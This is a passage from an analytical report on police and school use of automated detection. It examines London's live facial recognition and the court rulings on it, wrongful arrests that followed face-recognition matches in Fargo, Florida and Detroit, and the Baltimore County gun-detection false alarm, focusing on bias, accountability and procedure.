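The benefit also varies by area. The Met made about one arrest for every 3,000 faces scanned. Police in Hampshire and the Isle of Wight scanned 406,001 faces over a year and made 26 arrests, or about one for every 15,600, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*.

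Eight of the ten people falsely flagged in London were Black. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that Big Brother Watch called this "disturbing", while the Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample of the system's false alerts, the true share involving Black people could plausibly be from 44% to 97%.

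The likelihood that the imbalance arose by chance depends on who walked past the cameras. Suppose half the people scanned were Black, and everyone scanned was equally likely to set off a false alert. Eight or more of the ten false alerts would then involve Black people in about one in 18 such years. If only 30% of those scanned were Black, it would happen in about one in 600. The Met's reply is therefore reasonable if the cameras were mostly in places with large Black populations, and weak otherwise. Even if the reply is weak, ten alerts could not show whether the software or the watchlist caused the imbalance.

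### The laboratory's tests

The best evidence on the software comes from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, which the Met commissioned to test it. The laboratory ran the software on footage from real deployments and completed its report in March 2023. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Met's work on face recognition, told the High Court that the tests found no statistically significant differences in accuracy by race or gender. Nobody challenged this in court, though the judges did not see the text of the report. Outside court, people have disputed the Met's reading of the report, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*.

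False matches are so rare at these thresholds that a test may produce too few to compare groups. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not prove that the software treats everyone alike.

The tests did show that the length of the watchlist matters a great deal.

| Setting | Threshold | Faces scanned per false alert |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test, 1,000 people listed | 0.6 | 60,000 |
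| Laboratory test, 10,000 people listed | 0.6 | 6,000 |
| London streets, January to 10 September 2024 | 0.6, rising to 0.64 | 33,435 |
| London streets, year to September 2025 | 0.64 | about 300,000 |

With ten times as many people on the list, the software gave about ten times as many false matches, because it compared each passer-by with more people. On the streets, false alerts became much rarer as the threshold rose, although other conditions may also have changed.

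Essex Police paused live face recognition in March 2026 because of concerns about accuracy and bias. Biometric Update reports that the force later revised its procedures and said it was confident it could start again.

### How accurate cameras can still affect people unequally

As with Chicago's speed cameras, the choice of sites can affect groups unequally even if the software has an equally low error rate for each. Suppose 15% of a city's residents are Black, but police park their van where 60% of the people walking past are Black. A Black resident will then be 8.5 times as likely as a non-Black resident to set off a false alert.

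The Met chooses many of its sites by recorded crime. It divides London into hexagons 400 metres across and scores each on how many crimes it has had in three years, how harmful they were and how often they occurred. A "crime hotspot" is an area in the top quarter of its police district, either for its crime rate or for how fast that rate is rising. Every district therefore has hotspots, and a central committee decides which ones get the cameras. Like the placement of Chicago's gunshot sensors, this is a defensible way to find offenders, but recorded crime also reflects where police already look, especially for offences such as drug possession that victims rarely report.

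The make-up of the watchlist can add to the inequality. People tend to resemble others of their own ethnicity and sex, so false matches are probably more common within a group than between groups. If half of a 16,000-person watchlist is Black and 5% is Asian, a Black passer-by could be confused with any of 8,000 people and an Asian passer-by with any of 800. On the laboratory's figures, a false alert would be about ten times as likely for the Black passer-by as for the Asian one. Correct alerts would also fall mainly on the groups that police and courts have listed most often, however accurate the software.

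In the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026), Garbett, a Green Assembly member, argues that live face recognition disproportionately affects Black and brown communities. To test that claim properly, an auditor would need to know the ethnic make-up of the watchlists and of the people who pass the cameras. The make-up of the passers-by is hard to establish afterwards because the system deletes the data of everyone it does not match. As with the European border database, a rule that protects privacy also makes errors and biases harder to find.

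### The Bridges case

British courts have considered live face recognition twice. In the first case, Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged its use by South Wales Police. He believed that the force's cameras had captured his face at least twice, once at a protest against the arms trade. He lost in the High Court in 2019 but won in the Court of Appeal in 2020.

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and allows the state to interfere with it only "in accordance with the law". A published police policy can count as law for this purpose, but only if it is clear enough for people to foresee how it may affect them and does not let officers act arbitrarily.

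The Court of Appeal found that the South Wales policy left individual officers too much discretion over who went on the watchlist and where the cameras went. One category on the list was "other persons where intelligence is required", which could cover almost anyone. The policy had no criteria for choosing locations. Ball reports that the court also ruled that the force had not done enough to guard against racial or gender bias in the software. Under the public sector equality duty, British public bodies must consider how their actions affect different groups.

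*Bridges* did not ban live face recognition, and it gave other police forces a fairly clear idea of what a lawful policy needed. The court considered the effect on Bridges himself negligible because the police had not stopped him and the software had deleted his data almost instantly. It approved of that deletion and called it crucial.

### Why the High Court upheld the Met's policy

Thompson brought the second case with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. After he settled the claim about his stop, they challenged only the Met's policy of September 2024. They accepted that police may use live face recognition, but argued that the policy let officers put the cameras in almost any crowded part of London. Lord Justice Holgate and Mrs Justice Farbey dismissed the case on 21 April 2026.

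The judges found that the policy lets police use the cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect public events and vital infrastructure, or where they have specific intelligence that someone on a watchlist is likely to be present. The policy also defines who may go on each kind of watchlist. A senior officer must authorise each deployment in writing, after considering whether a less intrusive method would work and whether the benefit justifies the effect on people's rights. Holgate and Farbey concluded that these rules together prevent the arbitrary decisions that *Bridges* had criticised.

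The claimants relied on Martin Utley, a professor at University College London, who calculated that crime hotspots and the routes to them covered 85% of London. He later put the figure at 62%, counting only roads and paths. The Met replied that hotspots covered 25% of the city and that police could place cameras in only 7.6%. The judges refused to admit Utley's reports, because the area a policy covers does not determine whether its rules are clear. They were right about the legal test, since a clear rule can apply almost everywhere, but this means a policy can pass the test while allowing cameras across much of a city.

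The court's treatment of the watchlists is less convincing. Under the policy, police can list some suspects only if the offence is of a type common in the hotspot where they are looking. The Met conceded that there is no such link to the location for people wanted by the courts, suspects in serious crimes, or certain offenders under special supervision. People wanted by the courts accounted for more than half of the 962 arrests. The judges replied that adding such people to a list makes no difference to innocent passers-by. But the laboratory figures quoted in the same judgment show that longer lists produce more false alerts, though the extra risk to each person is tiny at the present threshold.

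### What the claimants did not argue

*The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) points out that the judgment left a great deal undecided. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, meaning that it interferes with people's rights more than its benefits justify. Nor did they argue that the Met had breached its equality duty, one of the arguments that had succeeded in Bridges's case. Their lawyer did suggest that the policy could lead to more cameras in areas where ethnic minorities live, but the judges found this point "faintly asserted". They accepted that a policy with discriminatory effects might fail the legal test. *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, takes this to mean that a claim with proper evidence of discrimination could succeed.

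The court also avoided ruling on how the Met applies its policy in practice. Records from April 2023 to December 2024 included watchlists of exactly the same size for different deployments. The judges agreed that this was unlikely to be a coincidence and that police may have used the same list in more than one place. If police still do this, they may not be tailoring each list to the local crime problem, as the policy requires. But most of the records predate the policy, and the claimants had not included the point in their formal case.

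In Bovens's terms, the Met had to explain its rules to a forum that could have struck them down, which is more than ShotSpotter's operators faced in *Foster*. But the officers who stopped Thompson never had to explain their decisions to a court. Thompson said he would seek to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal. As of early December 2026, it was not publicly known whether the Court of Appeal would hear the case.

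### The law promised in November 2026

On 4 November 2026 the government promised new legislation and an independent watchdog for police facial recognition (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). The watchdog would have the power to pause deployments, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Police would have to show, through independent tests, that their software does not discriminate by age, gender or race. A new code of practice would add more detailed rules. The government plans to include all this in its Police Reform Bill, which would cover England and Wales.

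Letting a watchdog pause deployments would be a real change. Essex Police decided for itself when to stop, and Thompson and Carlo had to sue and wait nearly two years for a ruling on the Met's policy. A watchdog could act much sooner, and could ask about sites and watchlists without waiting for a lawsuit. The proposed bias tests would be a smaller advance if they examined only the software, because they would miss inequalities caused by where police put the cameras and whom they put on watchlists.

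Big Brother Watch objects that codes of practice "offer little legal accountability if breached", and that the government is expanding use of the cameras fivefold before the safeguards exist. The strength of the objection depends on details the government has not settled, including what happens to a force that ignores the code. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who already oversees police use of these technologies, supports the plan but wants Parliament to define the safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

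Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality* reports that the government also wants to use live face recognition for "general immigration enforcement", including to find people who are in the country without permission. This would probably lengthen the watchlists and increase the share of people from ethnic minorities on them. More of the false alerts would then involve passers-by from those minorities, even if the software passed every bias test.

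## The same face match, two decisions: Fargo and other arrests

Live face recognition checks passers-by against a list of people police already want. Investigators also use the technology to identify unknown suspects, by comparing a suspect's picture with stored photographs. The result is a lead, and nobody has to act on it within seconds. In one of the cases below, eight months passed between the search and the arrest.

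### How a search produces a name

The picture an investigator submits is called a probe image. Software scores how similar the probe is to every stored photograph, much as live face recognition does with a watchlist, and returns a ranked list of candidates. The list may contain dozens or hundreds of faces, and the right one can be far down.

The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) on behalf of Robert Dillon, a Florida man whom police wrongly arrested, stresses that a face recognition search finds similar faces and doesn't establish identity. The search returns the closest faces in the database even if the right person's photograph isn't there, in which case every candidate is wrong.

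Larger databases produce more false matches, as longer watchlists do. One Florida system held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If one in a million photographs of other people resembled the suspect closely enough to get a high score, a search would turn up about 38 of them. A "93% match" does not have a 93% chance of being right, and the same is true of the scores behind live alerts.

### One match, two police forces

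In April and May 2025, a woman used fake identity cards to steal from banks in Fargo, North Dakota, and the neighbouring city of West Fargo, which has its own police. A West Fargo investigator ran the photograph from a fake card through software from Clearview AI, a company that searches pictures collected from the web. The software returned a social media photo of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Elizabethton, Tennessee, about 1,200 miles away. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) describes the search, drawing on the lawsuit Lipps filed that September.

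According to Lipps's complaint, West Fargo police declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match. WRGA's *Grandmother sues after alleged AI facial recognition error* (2026) quotes a captain there who reportedly called face recognition "close to a last-ditch effort". Fargo police had asked for the result, and their detective Lucas Heck sought a nationwide arrest warrant. Court documents described in Futurism's *AI Mistake Throws Innocent Grandmother in Jail for Nearly Six Months* show that a detective had judged Lipps's face, build and hair to match the suspect's.

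US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbour's children. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers flew her to North Dakota, where she could not pay the $100,000 bond. Her lawyer then obtained bank records showing that she was depositing Social Security cheques and buying petrol and cigarettes near her home at the time of the thefts. She left jail on Christmas Eve, after 163 days. She says she had lost her home, her car and her dog by then.

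The match may not explain all of that time. In Fox News' *Facial recognition error wrongfully imprisons grandmother*, Fargo's current police chief, Travis Stefonowicz, says Tennessee held her on a probation violation. He could not determine whether that or her fight against extradition caused the delay. But he says the detective did not learn she was in custody in North Dakota until 5 December, five weeks after her first court appearance there. Police first interviewed her on 19 December, and the case ended four days later.

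The software match made Lipps a suspect, and no officer in North Dakota would otherwise have thought of her. But both forces had the same match, so it cannot explain why only one of them sought her arrest. The comparison is limited because the two forces were investigating separate thefts and may have had different evidence. West Fargo's public account is also more limited than the complaint's. In a statement quoted in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), the force says only that it forwarded no charges against Lipps and lacked the evidence to charge anyone in its own case.

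The difference may also have less to do with the two investigators than with their employers. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that, according to the complaint, West Fargo's rules prohibited officers from relying only on a match. Fargo has acknowledged in court that it had no written policy on face recognition and gave no in-house training in it.

Several checks could have cleared Lipps before the marshals reached her.

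| Check | What it could have shown | Who says police skipped it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask which image West Fargo had searched | The face came from a fake card, not from security footage | Fargo's former chief |
| Interview Lipps | She had never been to North Dakota | Fargo's own timeline |
| Obtain her bank and travel records | She was in Tennessee during the thefts | Lipps's complaint |
| Show photographs to the bank tellers | Whether they recognised her | Lipps's complaint |

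The complaint also alleges that anyone who compared Lipps with the security footage should have seen the differences. The woman in the footage had a different build and lacked Lipps's neck tattoo. In this case, the detective apparently made the comparison but reached the wrong conclusion.

### What Fargo admits and what it denies

In March 2026, Fargo police initially said that they had used the right safeguards. A week later, on 24 March, then-chief Dave Zibolski admitted mistakes. He had only just discovered, eight months after the arrest, that the match came from West Fargo's software and not from a state database.

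Zibolski said his detectives had "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had searched with the security footage as well as the fake card. The photograph on a fake card may not show the person using it, as he pointed out, so even a correct match would have established only whose face was on the card.

He apologised for any damage to public trust but did not apologise to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. It remained open under Stefonowicz, and prosecutors can bring the charges again.

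In its answer to the lawsuit, Fargo denies that Heck presented the match as a positive identification or failed to investigate further. According to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, the city also claims qualified immunity and argues that any fault lies with Lipps or others outside its control. It wants the judge to dismiss the case permanently, as Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported on 2 December.

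Stefonowicz stresses that a prosecutor and a judge had found probable cause for the warrant. Their approval usually protects the officer who sought the warrant. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978) and later cases, the officer loses that protection if he deliberately or recklessly misled the judge about something essential to probable cause. The dispute over how Heck described the match may therefore matter more in court than his alleged failure to check her bank records, although those records led to her release.

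The day after Zibolski's admission, the Fargo Police Department adopted its policy *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), which treats a search result only as a lead. Officers must record how they confirmed the person's identity, with interviews and bank records among the suggested methods, and a supervisor must review the case before it goes to a prosecutor. Those rules address what went wrong. The policy also bars officers from using searches by other police forces, which is odd because the neighbouring force handled the match better. But it does send requests through approved centres, and those to the state's centre must go on a form, so there should be a record of what officers asked for.

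### A lookalike in the lineup

In the complaint, Lipps faults Heck for not showing the tellers photo lineups. Florida police did hold a photo lineup in another investigation, and it strengthened the case against an innocent man.

On the night of 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. According to Dillon's complaint, an officer photographed the security footage on a screen with his phone, and police ran the face search on those poor pictures. James Walters, a sergeant at the county sheriff's office, reported that the man was "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, a crab fisherman in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. When the lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, phoned him, Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. In January 2024, police showed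 the restaurant's manager six photographs. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100%" sure.

A lineup normally tests a suspicion based on something other than appearance, such as the suspect's car being near the scene, so an innocent suspect has no particular reason to look like the culprit. But facial recognition technology (FRT) had selected Dillon because he looked like the man in the footage. Police choose the other faces, called fillers, to resemble the suspect, so the fillers tend to look less like the culprit than he does. A witness who honestly compares six faces with her memory will tend to pick the lookalike. As Dillon's lawyers put it, her choice "does not corroborate the FRT match; it merely repeats it."

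Suppose, for illustration, that a witness picks the culprit 60% of the time when he is in the lineup, and picks an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. If police start out thinking there is a 50% chance their suspect is guilty, an identification raises that chance to 86%. But if an innocent suspect would be a lookalike whom witnesses pick 50% of the time, the same identification raises it only to 55%.

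The ACLU says that witnesses picked the wrong person from photographs in more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests known at the time. That share does not measure how often lookalikes fool witnesses, because when a witness rejects the photograph, there is usually no arrest to count.

The manager had not watched the man approach the girl, but she said he was a regular customer. That should have made her good at recognising him, but it also made Dillon, who lived at the other end of the state, a very unlikely suspect. O'Connell allegedly left this out of the warrant application, along with Dillon's denial and a search of licence plate readers that had found neither of his vehicles in the county. The plate search was weak evidence, since cameras miss many journeys, but the judge could have weighed it. The suspect had apparently ordered his food in advance, and police allegedly never asked McDonald's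 for the account or payment details.

A deputy arrested Dillon at his home in August 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charge in October after his lawyer produced evidence that Dillon had been at work, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026).

Three agencies have since placed responsibility for the decision elsewhere. Jacksonville Beach police said the decision to go ahead with a warrant was up to the State Attorney's Office. The sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would "probably kick you out of my office" for offering a face match as probable cause, although his own sergeant had supplied the 93% figure. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the database of 38.5 million images, blamed the Jacksonville Beach officer. This resembles Thompson's problem of many hands, but the records make it fairly easy to tell who did what. If the complaint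 is right, Walters passed on a misleading number, O'Connell withheld evidence against it, and no supervisor in O'Connell's department reviewed the warrant application.

Jacksonville Beach already had a written policy that treated results as "strictly investigative leads". It told officers to rely on the agency's "own identity determination" but did not explain what counted as one. An officer could reasonably have thought that a lineup was enough.

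An officer who compares the faces himself has the same difficulty as the manager, because the software has already chosen someone who looks like the suspect. Police in England relied on such a comparison after a face search wrongly led them to Alvi Choudhury. The force said it based the arrest on its officers' own visual assessment, but it also conceded that the software might be biased. Both can be true, because biased software would present officers with more innocent people from some ethnic groups, and the officers would still decide which of them to arrest. But the officers' assessment was not independent of the software, so it does little to show that bias didn't influence the arrest.

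### Sixteen known arrests

By September 2026 there were at least 16 known wrongful arrests in the United States after a face recognition match, according to Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. The first six people whose cases became public, by August 2023, were all Black. Biometric Update says those wrongly identified were "primarily Black people" but gives no current breakdown.

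Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases, because there is no national count of searches or of the arrests that follow them. Sixteen wrongful arrests would be 1.6% of 1,000 such arrests, but only 0.016% of 100,000.

The 16 are also only the known cases. Nate Freed Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, says police sometimes deliberately leave AI out of their notes, so a defendant may never learn of the search. Lipps and Dillon could prove where they had been, as could Jalil Richardson, whom the Jacksonville sheriff's office wrongly accused of stealing a car. Action News Jax's *Southwest Florida man sues Jacksonville police after AI-error leads to arrest* reports that he was freed because of his work timesheets. Someone without a job or a bank card would have more trouble proving where they had been, so their case would be less likely to be counted.

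Even a known wrongful arrest can be hard to classify. In 2021, police in Minnesota arrested Kylese Perryman, 19, over a carjacking and robberies and held him for five days. According to Minnesota Lawyer's *ACLU files suit over detention following faulty identification* (2023), his lawyers could not establish whether the software or a detective had misidentified him.

The racial pattern is strong, but the cases alone cannot show what caused it. The software may confuse Black faces more often, police may run more searches for Black suspects, or officers may check a match less carefully when the suspect is Black. Minnesota Lawyer cites a 2019 federal study that found Black men were up to 100 times as likely as white men to be misidentified. This supports the first explanation, but "up to" refers to the worst of many algorithms, and police may use better ones. To test the other two explanations,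 researchers would need records of every search, including those officers rightly dropped.

### Detroit's settlement

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A face search had matched him to a security image. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked him from a photo lineup. He spent about 30 hours in custody. He sued, and in June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to change how its police use face recognition.

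Detroit police may no longer arrest someone on a facial recognition search result alone, or on a result followed only by a lineup. They may hold the lineup only if independent evidence links the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers in the risks of facial recognition, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and to audit every case since 2017 in which police used it to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, whereas Fargo's police can change their own policy at any time. Under Detroit's rule, police could not have shown Dillon's photograph to the manager, because nothing apart from the search linked him to the restaurant.

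There is little evidence yet of the settlement's effect. The ACLU lists three wrongful arrests by Detroit police, in July 2019, January 2020 and February 2023, and none since the agreement. But the last was 16 months before the agreement, so the gap in listed arrests began before it. Futurism mentions a Detroit woman who sued in February 2025 over another alleged false match, but doesn't say when she was arrested. New cases may also take years to become public. Maryland police had an Oklahoma woman, Kimberlee Williams, wrongly arrested in June 2021, and her case became public only in April 2026. The audit of old warrants could be more informative, because it does not depend on the person arrested finding a lawyer or a reporter.

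## A cancelled gun alert at a Baltimore County school

Staff have minutes at most to check a software alert about a gun at a school, whereas police in Fargo and Jacksonville Beach had weeks or months to check a face match. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, software mistook a packet of crisps for a gun. Three safety officials checked the alert and cancelled it within about two minutes, but armed police still arrived 17 minutes later and handcuffed four teenagers.

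The alert came from Omnilert, a Virginia company whose software looks for guns in images from a school's existing security cameras. Baltimore County's school system introduced it in 2023 and had it in every school by spring 2024. The contract is worth $2.6 million over three years, according to The Baltimore Banner.

### Nineteen minutes on 20 October 2025

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement by the schools and the police, gives the main times. Many other details are allegations from a lawsuit the four students filed in November 2026, described in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

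Taki Allen, 16, was outside the school with three friends, waiting for a lift home from football practice. His coach had given him a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's software flagged what he was holding with a 90% confidence rating, and the company's reviewers looked at an image and passed the alert on. It went out at 7:04 pm to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the county police.

By 7:06, three people had reviewed and cancelled the alert: Eric Knox, the school system's executive director of school safety; Laura Marvin-Basta, a school safety manager; and Christopher Robinson, a police sergeant. The complaint says they recognised the bag of crisps. An automatic cancellation notice then went to everyone who had received the alert.

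At 7:17, the principal, Kate Smith, reported the alert to John Douglas, the school resource officer (a police officer assigned to the school). She allegedly sent him a screenshot of Allen. Because it was after school hours, Douglas called the local precinct. Officers responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" set out at 7:21, and the first arrived at 7:23.

At least six police cars came. Officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the four students to their knees and handcuffed them. The complaint says police searched all four, but CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that they searched only one. PC Gamer's *Multiple police cars showed up to a school* reports that officers noticed the blue bag in a bin about three minutes after stopping the students. One officer told the students that "AI is not the best". Another thanked them for not running away,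 because "that would have been a real problem", according to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*.

### What each party knew and could do

Under the school system's rules, only its central safety department could validate or cancel an alert. The department notified the police if it validated an alert, and nobody was supposed to do anything more if it cancelled one. Principals received alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes".

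| Party | What they knew | What they could do | Explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnilert's reviewers | An image that "closely resembled a gun" | Forward the alert to the school system | The system "operated as designed" |
| Knox, Marvin-Basta and Robinson | The image; they saw no gun | Validate or cancel | The school system says they followed the process |
| Smith | The image and a video, but not the cancellation | Contact central safety staff | She did not know about the cancellation |
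| Douglas | Smith's report and, allegedly, her screenshot | Ask the precinct for help | It was after school hours |
| Officers at the scene | A reported weapon and, allegedly, the picture | Stop someone on reasonable suspicion | They acted "appropriately and proportionally" on their information |

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and reported in November 2025 that Smith had opened the alert in a text message, followed the link to a video and enlarged the image. Zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the text announcing the cancellation. Smith also tried to contact safety staff. She noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the school grounds.

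The school system told investigators that principals had received in-person training before it switched Omnilert on, but it produced no attendance records. Smith had received no training on Omnilert, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises a report by the technology site Ars Technica. The school system's spokesperson also seemed unsure of the rules. The Baltimore Banner reported that week that she first said Smith had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer, then clarified that administrators should work directly with central security staff.

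Lon Engel, a lawyer for the students, told WMAR-2 News that Smith "overrides the cancellation". His claim suggests she knew about the cancellation, which conflicts with the inspector general's account. The difference could matter in court, because gross negligence generally requires worse conduct than missing a text message.

UA.News also reports that Smith told Douglas in her message that the object "might not" be a weapon. The complaint quotes a later exchange in which Douglas told her it had been a "bag of chips not a gun", with a laughing emoji, and she replied, "Bwahahaha, thanks for checking". The reply was callous, given what had just happened to four of her students, but it also suggests that she thought she had only asked someone to take a look. By the time her request reached the officers, it had become a report of a person with a weapon, with no mention of her doubt.

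The public could easily blame Smith for the failures of the whole system. She could have kept trying the safety office before involving the police. But the school system sent gun alerts to her phone and did not show that it had taught her how to respond to them.

The police had even more reason to know that the alert was false. One of their sergeants had helped cancel it 15 minutes before they sent anyone, and ten people in the department had received the original message. Whoever took Douglas's call could have asked whether the safety department had validated the alert, as Roseville's dispatchers ask whether another agency still wants a car. The complaint also alleges that the officers on their way to Kenwood had the picture of Allen but drew their guns without looking at it, which would have taken seconds.

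### Whether the technology worked as intended

Omnilert and the school system both said the program had worked. Myriam Rogers, then the superintendent, said in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* that it "did what it was supposed to do", which was to send an alert for people to check. Omnilert said in its 2026 statement to WMAR-2 News that it sends anything that could be a firearm for review because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". It added that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

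This is a fair description of the first two minutes. A system designed to catch nearly every gun will flag some crisp packets, and the safety staff dismissed this one quickly. But the system also sent messages to 15 phones, where the original alert still opened more than ten minutes after it was cancelled. Smith would probably not have called anyone if the word "cancelled" had appeared across the picture. According to the complaint, the school system had chosen to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's reviewers approved an alert. The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.

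It is also unclear how well the company's own review worked. Its spokesman, Blake Mitchell, blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen was holding it, and said the image still looked like a gun to most people. Police showed Allen the image, and he said, "It looked like a bag of chips." Omnilert declined to release it, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders cannot judge whether the reviewers' mistake was understandable or careless.

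### The finding of no bias

Allen and his friends are Black. The inspector general had received complaints that the software targets students of colour, but concluded that it "did not show any bias" when it flagged Allen because, according to The Baltimore Banner, it analyses only a moving object, not a person's race or gender. The investigators said the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the bag itself.

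Software can still make more mistakes about one group without any information about race, for example if it has more trouble recognising objects in darker hands. A single alert is not enough to tell whether that happens. The school system has received thousands of alerts, so an auditor could compare how often Black and white students set off false ones, allowing for how much time each group spends on camera. The placement of the system is less likely to cause bias here than with Chicago's gunshot sensors, because every school in the county has it.

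The finding also covers only the software. After 7:06, what happened to the students depended on a principal, a resource officer, a dispatcher and the officers who came. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, has asked whether Smith would have called for help if the boys had been white. Engel, asked whether the same failures would have happened with white students, answered, "Probably not." The inspector general's conclusion cannot settle this either way. Answering the question would take records of how police responded to similar reports about white teenagers, including how many officers came and whether they drew their guns or used handcuffs.

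The public statements since the incident contain no such comparison. Omnilert cited the inspector general's finding in its response to the lawsuit. The finding may help the company, but it is not a defence for the police.

### "Fewer than 1%" is not "99% false"

The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the alerts in Baltimore County required anyone to notify the police. The New Republic took this to mean that 99% of alerts "have been false positives". The students' complaint makes a similar claim, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*.

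An alert can be correct and still not need a police response. The software may detect a resource officer's pistol, or a realistic toy that staff can deal with by phoning a parent. Charles County, Maryland, also uses Omnilert. Its head of school safety, Jason Stoddard, says the county has had no false positives, but he also describes calling the parents of students who had been playing with toy weapons. He apparently does not count those alerts as false, though others might.

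Still, most of Baltimore County's alerts were probably false. Engel says there are 12 false positives a day. The system monitors 7,000 cameras according to the school system, or 9,500 according to the inspector general. If Engel is right, each camera produces a false alert only about once every two years. But students bring guns to school so rarely that even this low rate can make nearly all alerts false.

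A dozen false alerts a day do little harm if reviewers cancel them and every other recipient ignores them. Suppose each alert went to 15 people, and each person overlooked a cancellation and called the police once in 10,000 alerts. With 12 false alerts a day, police would respond to between six and seven cancelled alerts a year. If only three people received each alert, police would respond to about one a year. The inspector general recommended that the safety department review how many people receive alerts. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also cites the report's concern that the school system loses control over alert notifications once police are involved.

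The inspector general also recommended training twice a year for senior school staff and the police. The school system agreed to adopt the recommendations and said it had retrained administrators and its police partners that November. In Bovens's terms, the inspector general was a forum that could question the school system and demand a written reply, but it had no comparable authority over the officers' decision to draw their guns. Julian Jones, a county councillor who had asked for a review, examined the incident with both agencies and then commended their response.

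### The students' lawsuit

On 17 November 2026, Allen, Yui-Osa Ogbeide, Devon Thompson Jr. and Keith Winfield III sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, its Board of Education, Smith, Knox and police officers in Baltimore County Circuit Court. The students allege unreasonable searches and seizures, false arrest, false imprisonment, negligence and gross negligence. Engel also mentions product liability. The students want damages and an order barring the school system from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures. The school system and the police declined to comment. Omnilert apologised for the students' fear and said it would respond in court.

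The constitutional claims may be hard to win, because officers who hear that someone at a school has a weapon usually have grounds to stop a person who matches the description. But the picture showed one boy with something in his hand, and police handcuffed four, so they will have to justify separately how they treated the other three.

The negligence claims concern whether the other defendants took enough care, for example in training principals and making sure a cancelled alert stayed cancelled. They do not depend on what the officers reasonably believed. This may explain why the students are suing Knox, who made the right decision about the alert but ran the department responsible for the procedure. Thompson's approach would support suing Knox, since Thompson holds the people who oversee a process responsible for defects they should have noticed.

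### The shooting that Omnilert missed

Omnilert is also defending a lawsuit over an alert it did not send. On 22 January 2025, nine months before the Kenwood incident, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed Josselin Corea Escalante, 16, and wounded others before killing himself. The school had Omnilert's system, but it sent no alert before the shooting.

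Antonyous Henin, a student whom the gunman shot in the arm, sued Omnilert and the installer, System Integrations, on 1 May 2026. NewsChannel 5 reports that he accuses Omnilert of product liability, negligent misrepresentation and breaking Tennessee's consumer protection law. He accuses the installer of negligence in setting up, testing and maintaining the system. The complaint quotes marketing claims of "unparalleled reliability" and detection "before a shot is fired". After the shooting, Omnilert allegedly removed the first phrase and similar ones from its website and added warnings that the system could produce false alerts and needed human verification.

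Omnilert's answer about Antioch resembles the one it gave about Kenwood. The company told WPLN News that its system "did not malfunction in any way". The school district had put the software on only about a quarter of Antioch's cameras, and the only cafeteria camera with the software was pointing at a different part of the room. That camera later sent an alert about guns that police had drawn, which Omnilert considers proof that the software worked. A district spokesman said instead that the gunman had not been close enough to the camera.

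If Omnilert is right, the software could not have seen the gun. But its customers may not have understood how much Omnilert's promises depended on where they installed the software. In Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026), the lawyer Timothy Pastore suggests that failure to warn may be the most consequential claim, because it could succeed even if the product worked as designed. He adds that the changes to the website may not be admissible as evidence of fault. Courts generally exclude evidence of improvements made after an accident, so that companies are not discouraged from making them.

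Escalante's parents have sued the school district and the city government, according to Nashville Scene. They allege negligence, citing both the system's failure to identify the gun and the gunman's history of violence. A missed gun can therefore lead to lawsuits against the vendor, the installer and the operator.

### Why a miss brings more blame than a false alert

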